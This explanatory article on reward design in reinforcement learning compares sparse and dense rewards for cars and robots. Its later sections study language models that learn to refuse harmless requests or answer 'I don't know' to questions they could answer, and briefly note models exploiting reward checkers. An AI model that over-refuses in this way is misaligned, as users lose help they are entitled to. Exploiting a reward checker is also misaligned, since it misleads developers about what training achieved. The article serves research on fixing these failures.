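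Where shaping stays in the reward, designers can check it for side effects. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return next to the shaped one. When a trained agent does something undesirable, they suggest calculating the run's return, then changing the run just enough to remove the behaviour and calculating the return again. If the undesirable run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The car on the ramp scores 28.5 with the behaviour and 28 without it, so the designer should change the reward. The inspection robot scores about 5 with the behaviour and 14 without it, which suggests the problem is in the training, so a designer could try starting the robot closer to its viewpoint before adding another penalty. The check works only on behaviour that someone has already noticed. Sivashangaran and colleagues describe the rapid steering as a problem only after it had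 failed on the real robot.

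## How far denser rewards speed up learning

If a reward already ranks reaching the goal above standing still, and standing still above crashing, making it denser can't improve the objective. The only possible benefit is that the agent reaches a good policy sooner, or reaches one at all. In published comparisons, agents with dense rewards usually learn faster. Agents with sparse rewards sometimes catch up or finish ahead, and sometimes learn nothing.

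### Distance and delay in a pursuit model

Vastola and Rajan worked out mathematically how spatial and temporal sparsity affect learning speed. In their model, an agent tries to meet a moving target. It observes some features of the target, such as its velocity, then commits to a whole sequence of velocities of its own and ends up wherever they take it. Its return is

−(α/2) Σ‖uₜ‖²Δt + g(κ/2π)^(D/2) exp(−κ‖x − f‖²/2)

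where uₜ is the agent's velocity at step t, Δt is the length of a step, x is where the agent finishes, f is where the target finishes, and D is the number of spatial dimensions. The first term is a cost for effort. The second is a bump of reward around the target, with a width of about 1/√κ. A large κ makes the bump narrow and the reward spatially sparse. The reward is also temporally sparse, because the bump depends only on where the agent ends up.

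The agent learns with REINFORCE. Without effort costs or features, the time it needs to reduce its error from d to a small value ε is proportional to

Ei(d²/2) − Ei(ε²/2)

where Ei is the exponential integral, a function that grows roughly like eˣ/x. The errors are in target widths. Exploration noise adds to the effective width, because an agent that scatters its attempts sometimes hits a target it wasn't aiming at.

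*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-step version with a dense reward, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Learning time is then proportional to log(d/ε). The table applies these formulas to an agent that must get within a tenth of a target width. Each column gives learning times relative to the time needed from one target width away.

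| Starting distance, in target widths | Dense reward | Sparse reward | Sparse reward, exploration matched to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 86 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4,600 | 27 |

Far from the target, almost no attempt earns the sparse reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Vastola and Rajan derive a remedy, shown in the last column, that keeps the exploration noise about as large as the remaining distance. Learning time then grows with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially, but the remedy saves time only when the target is at least about three widths away.

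Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the agent starts about one width off along each axis, each added dimension multiplies the time by roughly four, partly because the formula lowers the bump as D rises. The number of time steps has no such effect. Temporal sparsity instead adds a second phase of learning. The agent first learns to reach the target by a wasteful route, then straightens the route to save effort, and its error in this second phase shrinks exponentially.

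### An early penalty and a late reward

For a car, this suggests that an arrival reward is hard to learn from mainly because few sequences of actions earn it, and less because it comes late. A progress term would then help mainly by rewarding individual safe moves. But almost any careless sequence of actions triggers a collision penalty, so the agent learns about crashing long before it learns about arriving.

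The model doesn't show that delay is harmless in general. Its agent can make up for a bad step with a later one, since only the sum of the velocities matters, whereas a car can't undo a crash. The agent also can't react to anything during the episode, and its policy is linear, with separate parameters for each step. The analysis follows the average update, which removes the noise that makes long episodes difficult in practice. The model also omits discounting, which would shrink a late arrival reward more than an early crash penalty.

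The model's fixed exploration noise matters most for standing still. The agent in the model never stops trying unless the designer changes the noise, whereas the car on the ten-cell road freezes because its chance of setting off keeps shrinking.

Even with fixed noise, an agent can get stuck if effort is penalised, which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting". Suppose the target is four widths from rest, aiming at its centre earns 0.40 on average, and the effort of getting there carries a penalty of 0.16. The best policy aims slightly short and earns about 0.25 after the penalty. But an agent whose average action starts less than 1.25 widths from rest drifts back to doing almost nothing, because moving a little further would add more penalty than reward. Their dense reward has only one optimum, close to the target, so a dense reward can prevent an agent from getting stuck as well as speed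 up learning.

### When sparse rewards catch up

X-ray researchers often have to turn a crystal until the beam runs along one of its axes of symmetry. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do this from the pattern of diffracted spots, using two rotations of up to 10 degrees per step. Their dense reward on step t was

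100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t)

where dₜ is the angle to the nearest target after step t. The agent also earned 100 for getting within five degrees of a target in 50 steps. A sparse version kept the final 100 but replaced the formula with −1 on every step. Over five training runs each, agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end.

Oppliger and colleagues compared the two rewards only on cubic crystals, which are a fairly easy case for a sparse reward. A cubic crystal has six equivalent target directions, so a random orientation falls within five degrees of one about 1.1% of the time, and a wrong turn only wastes time. A tetragonal crystal has a third as many targets, so a random orientation would be about a third as likely to land near one.

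A sparse reward can also produce a better final policy than a dense one. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target. One reward, used in episodes of 1,000 steps, was minus the fingertip's distance to the target on each step, or 1 when the fingertip was inside the target. Another was −1 on every step until the fingertip came to rest at the target, which ended the episode. Agents with the distance reward learned faster and more steadily, but after training, agents with the constant penalty reached a large target about three times as fast and a small one about twice as fast, averaged over 30 runs.

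With the small target, the constant-penalty agents scored higher on the distance reward than the agents trained on it, so the latter had failed to learn to maximize it. But the two groups differed in more than reward density, because only the constant-penalty agents had to stop at the target to finish. That may be why they also stayed there longer. On two real robot arms, the constant-penalty agents had only a marginal advantage in speed.

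A constant penalty suits this task because the arm can't end an episode by failing. When time ran out, Vasan and colleagues moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target and penalized the agent for the time the reset took. A car that could escape the penalty by crashing might learn to crash, like the novice on the ten-cell road.

Vasan and colleagues could tell in advance whether the sparse reward was likely to work by counting how often an untrained, random policy reached the goal. They considered ten successes in 20,000 steps enough. At that rate, with 256 steps in each mini-batch, about one update in eight includes a success. The time limit affects this count. One robot arm averaged 13 successes with a limit of 150 steps but only 8 with a limit of 750, perhaps because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions. They chose time limits with this count in mind, and all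 four of their real robots learned from camera images, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience.

Learning can stall if success is too rare at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In mazes, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. In FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

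### Two results from simulated driving

Cars can learn to drive from sparse rewards and penalties alone if they get enough practice. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cars learned this way by driving among copies of themselves for 24 hours on one graphics processor. They reached 99.8% of their goals, or 99.4% when the many cars that start almost at their goals are left out. In tests on 10,000 new traffic scenes, an average of 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road.

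The paper's text reports one billion training steps and its figures show two billion, which is three to six years of driving at ten steps per second. Each goal was a place that a human driver had reached within nine seconds, so even random driving sometimes got there. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars, the success rate fell to 54%, then rose to 100% after 15 minutes of further training on those scenes.

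The researchers warn that these cars can freeze too if they receive collision penalties before any of them reach a goal. This is a risk because most cars hit something within ten steps at first. The researchers don't report how often the cars freeze. Their remedy is a larger bonus for varied actions, so that more cars reach a goal early in training.

The simulator can also remove a car when it collides, without penalising it. On the ten-cell road with an arrival reward of 1, this would raise the novice's average return for setting off from −0.79 to +0.11, so the novice would keep practising. But the reward would then favour driving unless a crash was certain, and a designer who cared about safety would have to bring the penalty back later.

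A sparse reward can fail completely on longer trips. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained cars in CARLA to follow a route without traffic and to overtake a slower vehicle, in episodes of up to 100 seconds. The sparse reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The dense reward combined terms for progress, speed, lane-keeping, stalling and collisions, with large bonuses for success.

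Every agent learned a world model, a neural network that compresses the car's observations and predicts how the scene will change. The policy trained on sequences generated by this model, each 15 steps (1.5 seconds) long. Khanzada and Kwon also tested a combination of the two rewards, in which a teacher first trained on the dense reward. A student then trained on the sparse reward while its world model learned to match the internal states of the teacher's world model. The student did not copy the teacher's actions or value estimates, so the dense reward could affect how it represented the road but not what counted as success.

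| Training | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse reward | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse reward, with the teacher's world model | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |

The car trained with only the sparse reward had 25 collisions per kilometre on the lane-following training routes. Crashing and waiting both earned 0, so the car did not learn to stand still.

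On the overtaking training routes, the teacher reached the goal in 95% of runs but completed the overtaking manoeuvre in only 71%. The student did both in 93%. This fits the idea that the sparse reward kept the student closer to the actual task. On new routes, the student's success rate was still poor at 6.2%, though about 27 times the teacher's, and both cars had more than 27 collisions per kilometre. The student needs the teacher's training in addition to its own.

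It's unclear how the student first reached the goal. Khanzada and Kwon credit its better model of how the scene changes, but accurate predictions alone don't get it there.

### Relabelling failures as successes

Hindsight relabelling produces more reward from failed episodes without a shaping term. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) credits the method to Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017). The method requires a policy that takes the goal as an input. If a car on the ten-cell road sets out for the tenth cell but reaches only the fourth, the algorithm stores the trip as it happened, then adds a copy with the fourth cell as the goal, so the last move in the copy earns the arrival reward.

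*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) writes a relabelled step as

(xₜ, uₜ, g′, r′, xₜ₊₁)

where xₜ is the state, uₜ is the action, g′ is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and r′ is the reward recalculated for that goal. The agent first learns to reach nearby places, which helps it get to more distant ones.

Relabelling can't help with a collision-only reward, which has no goal to replace. It also does little for a car that has already stopped moving, because the car never reaches a new cell that could serve as a goal. Relabelling can also make driving look safer than it is. The novice covers four cells without a crash on only 41% of attempts, but only trips that reach the fourth cell are relabelled with it as their goal, so all of those trips count as successes. The penalties in the original episodes have to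 correct this bias.

Khanzada and Kwon also tried relabelling, with new goals up to five steps ahead. In lane following, it raised the sparse-reward agent's success rate to 66% on training routes and 46% on new ones, about the same as with the dense reward. But on the training routes the car crossed lane markings 159 times per kilometre, compared with 26 for the dense-reward agent. In overtaking, the agent trained with relabelling succeeded in only about 1% of runs on training routes. On new routes it got ahead of the slower vehicle in 45% of runs but almost never completed the manoeuvre, perhaps because relabelling rewarded it for reaching a place, while overtaking also requires returning to the lane. Combining relabelling with the teacher's world model reduced success to 2% or less in both tasks, and Khanzada and Kwon did not test why.

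Relabelling seems well suited to parking, where a vehicle may have to move away from the space to line up with it. A reward for reducing distance penalises that move. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes training a simulated 100-kilogram rover, which steers with all four wheels and can't turn on the spot, in a similar task. It had to get within 15 centimetres of a target beside an obstacle, facing any direction.

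The rover received −1 for each step it was not at the target and 1 for reaching it, with penalties of 10 for coming within 5 centimetres of the obstacle and 100 for leaving the work area. At γ = 0.99, a rover that never moved would lose a discounted total of 100 in step penalties, so it had a reason to move. With 16 relabelled goals, the rover reached 97% of its targets and 95% of a new set. An existing method based on reward shaping reached 29% and 24%. Deflesselle and colleagues also used a newer learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from relabelling.

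In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) used a dense reward for parallel parking, with terms for distance, alignment, time, changes of direction and the share of the car inside the parking lane. They warn that too large a collision penalty makes the car freeze or avoid the parking area. Single training runs with standard learning settings consistently failed, so they used an automated search to tune the reward and the learning algorithm together. Relabelling leaves fewer weights to tune, though Deflesselle and colleagues still had to choose the sizes of their penalties.

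### Scoring steps or answers in language models

Developers who train language models on reasoning problems face a similar choice between outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, and process rewards, which score each step. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are reliable if the answer checker is, but don't show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they often come from another trained model, whose mistakes the language model can learn to exploit.

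A common training method samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the outcome reward provides no signal when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, a group of eight answers is entirely wrong 85% of the time. A collision-only reward likewise provides no signal for a batch of drives in which no car crashes. Process rewards can still rank a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

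*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward for small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 1,319 test questions.

| Training reward | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

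Process rewards alone gave the best result, even though the test measured only final answers. The untrained model already solved a third of the problems, so the rarity of success is unlikely to fully explain this advantage. Process rewards may have helped by crediting the right steps. But adding a little process reward to the outcome reward lowered accuracy. These figures don't show whether training on outcomes alone would have caught up with more time.

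The benefit of denser rewards can depend on the model. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) compares partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward for putting a document's parts back in order. The two worked about equally well for a Llama model, but the all-or-nothing reward was much worse for a Qwen model.

It can also be hard to find a useful score for each step. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying scores based on rules, on another model's judgement and on the model's own uncertainty. None helped, across three model sizes and two datasets. A score that seemed plausible for linear algebra also differed greatly from one for logical inference.

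## Refusal and abstention in language models penalised for harm or error

A language model can avoid a penalty by refusing a request or saying "I don't know", much as a car can avoid collisions by staying parked. If developers score a model only on harm, a refusal earns the highest possible score on every prompt. If they also reward correct answers, which is like rewarding the car for arriving, the model scores higher by answering than by refusing only when it succeeds often enough.

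The comparison is limited because a refusal is sometimes the right response, whereas a parked car never completes its trip. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with most of their knowledge, so they don't need practice the way a novice driver does. Developers usually reward them for being helpful too. Even so, training can stop a model from answering questions it would still get right.

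### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

m = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a rational agent would answer only above that threshold, which is 50% for λ = 1 and 82% for λ = 4.5. A car that gets a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of λ for colliding has the same break-even success rate.

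Several research groups train models with this rule to discourage confident falsehoods. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that gradient training can instead make the model stop answering. In their analysis, the model answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and training adjusts v, as in the earlier example of a car deciding whether to set off.

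The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model can choose to abstain during training, and the questions share the mechanism that sets v. In the mathematical model, v is a baseline common to all questions plus a weight times a confidence signal between 0 and 1.

For example, let λ be 4.5, and suppose 80% of the questions are hard and the rest are easy. The model gets hard questions right 25% of the time and easy ones 95% of the time. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. The model therefore loses 2.4 points per question by answering everything, gets 0 by answering nothing, and gains 0.15 by answering only the easy questions. Answering nothing is a learning failure, which happens because losses on the hard questions lower the common baseline and make the model less likely to answer the easy ones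 too. If each question had its own v, training would reach the right decision on almost all of them.

The model can escape by putting more weight on the confidence signal, so that easy questions stand out from hard ones. But the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, and the signal cannot exceed 1, so escaping can take a very long time.

### Why staying close to the base model doesn't help

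Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting away from the base model, the version from which training started. One might expect this to prevent total silence. For a single question, the slope that training follows is

p(1 − p)[m − β(v − v₀)]

where β is the weight of the drift penalty and v₀ is the base model's value of v. The factor p(1 − p), which also slowed the parked car's recovery, multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull back towards the base model, so both forces fade together as the model stops answering.

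The pull grows slowly as v moves away from v₀. If the base model answers 88% of questions and β is 0.01, the pull in the bracket is only 0.09 when p reaches 0.001, compared with an average push of 2.4 in the example. Complete silence adds a total drift penalty of only about 0.02 per question but raises the average reward by about 2.1.

The standard drift penalty averages over the trained model's own responses, so answers the model no longer gives contribute little to it. Che and colleagues show that averaging over the base model's responses instead would make the penalty for complete silence infinite and keep the answer rate from falling below a level roughly proportional to β.

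On the usual training curve, a model that stops answering looks like one that is improving. A model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward, which rises towards zero as the model stops answering. In the car example, the chance of setting off falls as 1/(|m|t), so the average reward is about −1/t, whatever the size of the average loss |m|. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for their model, up to logarithmic factors. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to track the share of questions answered.

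### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method mentioned earlier, compares several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the model rarely answers, this division cancels out the size of the penalty.

Suppose a group of G responses contains one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The average reward is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's normalised reward is therefore √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight responses, these values are 2.65 and −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9.

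The effective penalty is then 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. With λ = 4.5, training encourages the model to answer questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, although answering them loses points on average under the rule as written. This happens only when the model answers much less often than once per group. When it answers more often, normalisation changes how fast the model learns but leaves the threshold roughly where the designer put it. On questions between the two thresholds, these opposing effects keep the answer rate at around one response per group.

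Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new groups. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because the expected effect of the reward per sampled response stays the same.

### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions and a λ of 4.5. The model answered four in five of the training questions correctly 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest correctly at least 90% of the time. It had to begin its output with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't explain the result.

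They then looked at 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

Paired runs left out the reward updates from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones in the original runs. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the paired control, and the gradient of the drift penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

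A 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. In a single run, its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

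### Moving abstention out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. Developers then apply the threshold only when they deploy the model, by withholding answers with a confidence below λ/(1 + λ). The training reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes honest confidence the best report. The weight α must be above 1, because otherwise the model could gain by giving worse answers. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, but one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets 1. With α = 2, their averages are 1.39 and 1.

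In three runs of the smaller model with α = 2, the share of high-accuracy questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single run of the larger model, 98% of high-accuracy questions ended above the threshold, with an accuracy of 94% and a squared error of 0.05.

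The confidence came from a small component that reads the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words. Both models came from one family and answered short questions, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test refusals in free-form text. Their proof also does not cover an ordinary language model that uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, the kind that collapsed in the experiments.

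### Models that say "I don't know" in their own words

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a λ of 1 to train models that could abstain in ordinary language. They also saw abstention rise quickly early in training. Most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups the abstentions always have the higher reward. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other three using the training rule.

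| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The error penalty made the model abstain on more than half the questions, including some it could have answered. But the model scored much better under the rule than one trained only to be correct, so its caution mostly helped. The higher score in the last row shows that training with the fixed penalty fell slightly short of the best policy. The penalty had a stronger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where abstention rose from 32.5% to 83.0% and correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

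Gao and colleagues reward abstention only if every answer in the group is wrong. If any answer is correct, abstaining loses 1, the same as a wrong answer. In an early stage, they also train on some questions without penalising errors, so that groups without a correct answer have no effect. Their rule changes the task. For example, a model that always attempts a question and is right 20% of the time would produce at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight. Training would therefore usually push it to answer, even though abstaining scores better under the original rule.

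*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right, reaching 0 at a success rate of 50%. This keeps the threshold at 50% but widens the gap in reward between the right and wrong decisions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward during training when a model that searches for information abstains too often or too rarely.

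A fixed penalty of 1 doesn't always make models abstain indiscriminately. In *TruthRL* (2025), it raised abstention on one group of questions and lowered it on another. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions in that study may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. With λ = 1, group normalisation also leaves the intended threshold unchanged.

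### Improving before the model gives up

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a choice between a safe response that always scores b and an attempt that scores r if it passes a check and 0 otherwise. If attempts pass with probability p, they score higher on average when pr is greater than b. Adding λ to every score in the earlier rule gives this one, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ.

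Models were trained to find bugs in code, solve logic problems, and answer school maths questions with the option of saying "I don't know". None of the runs that started with pr above b ended with the model giving up on attempts. When pr started slightly below b, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough.

In one logic task, where pr started at 95% of b, the model's attempts declined in all four runs but then recovered, and the model ended up attempting 68% to 85% of the relevant problems. In four control runs, the researchers rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so better attempts earned no extra reward. The model stopped attempting these problems in all four control runs.

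They also tried a schedule like the one Knox and colleagues proposed for collision penalties. On harder logic problems, they gave no reward for the safe response at first, then raised its reward once the model had improved. The model still attempted at least 67% of the relevant problems in all three runs. When it trained with the final rewards from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps. Rewarding attempts too heavily caused false alarms. Two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy when the expected reward for an attempt was three times that of the safe response.

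### Training for harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that rewarding harmlessness made Anthropic's models evasive. The paper explains that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and easier to learn than being helpful. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to respond well. Using a larger share of prompts that asked for help partly solved the problem.

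A collision-only reward does not depend on whether a car arrives, but a reward for harmlessness can favour unhelpful responses. One reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons picked the more helpful of two responses significantly less often than chance.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced the evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They kept human judgements of helpfulness but replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harmlessness with those of an AI model, which compared responses using written principles. The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of avoiding the subject.

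The closest parallel to a collision-only reward is in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues. In early runs, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful prompts and rewarded it only for safety. An answer earned the maximum reward if an automatic filter gave it a low score for every kind of harm, so an apology, an irrelevant remark or a blank response could earn it. The reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. Refusing was optimal on the training prompts, and the model generalised it to harmless prompts, which the reward never covered.

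Kim and colleagues added harmless prompts with a separate reward for completing the task, along with prompts that only look harmful. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Including the prompts that only look harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

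Excessive refusal remains a problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) still mixes harmless prompts into training to keep it from collapsing into strict refusals. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards the model for recognising that a prompt is harmless, for acting on that judgement, and for giving a useful answer.

OpenAI changed the reward for responses to risky prompts themselves. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. The reward is

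helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, much as a stationary robot earned nothing under Floreano and Mondada's formula. A response can also count as helpful if it explains the refusal or offers a safe alternative.

The formula gives harmful and useless answers the same reward, 0. If a safe alternative earns 0.5, a fully helpful answer that scores either 1 or 0 for safety has a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being completely safe is above 50%. How strongly the formula discourages harm therefore depends on how much helpfulness credit refusals and safe alternatives receive.

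The new reward did not make the model less safe overall. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe with the new reward and 87% with refusal training. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 Thinking had a similar advantage over the earlier model o3, although those two differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, the new model gave slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about illegal activity, according to automatic grading, though the researchers think most of these were less severe.
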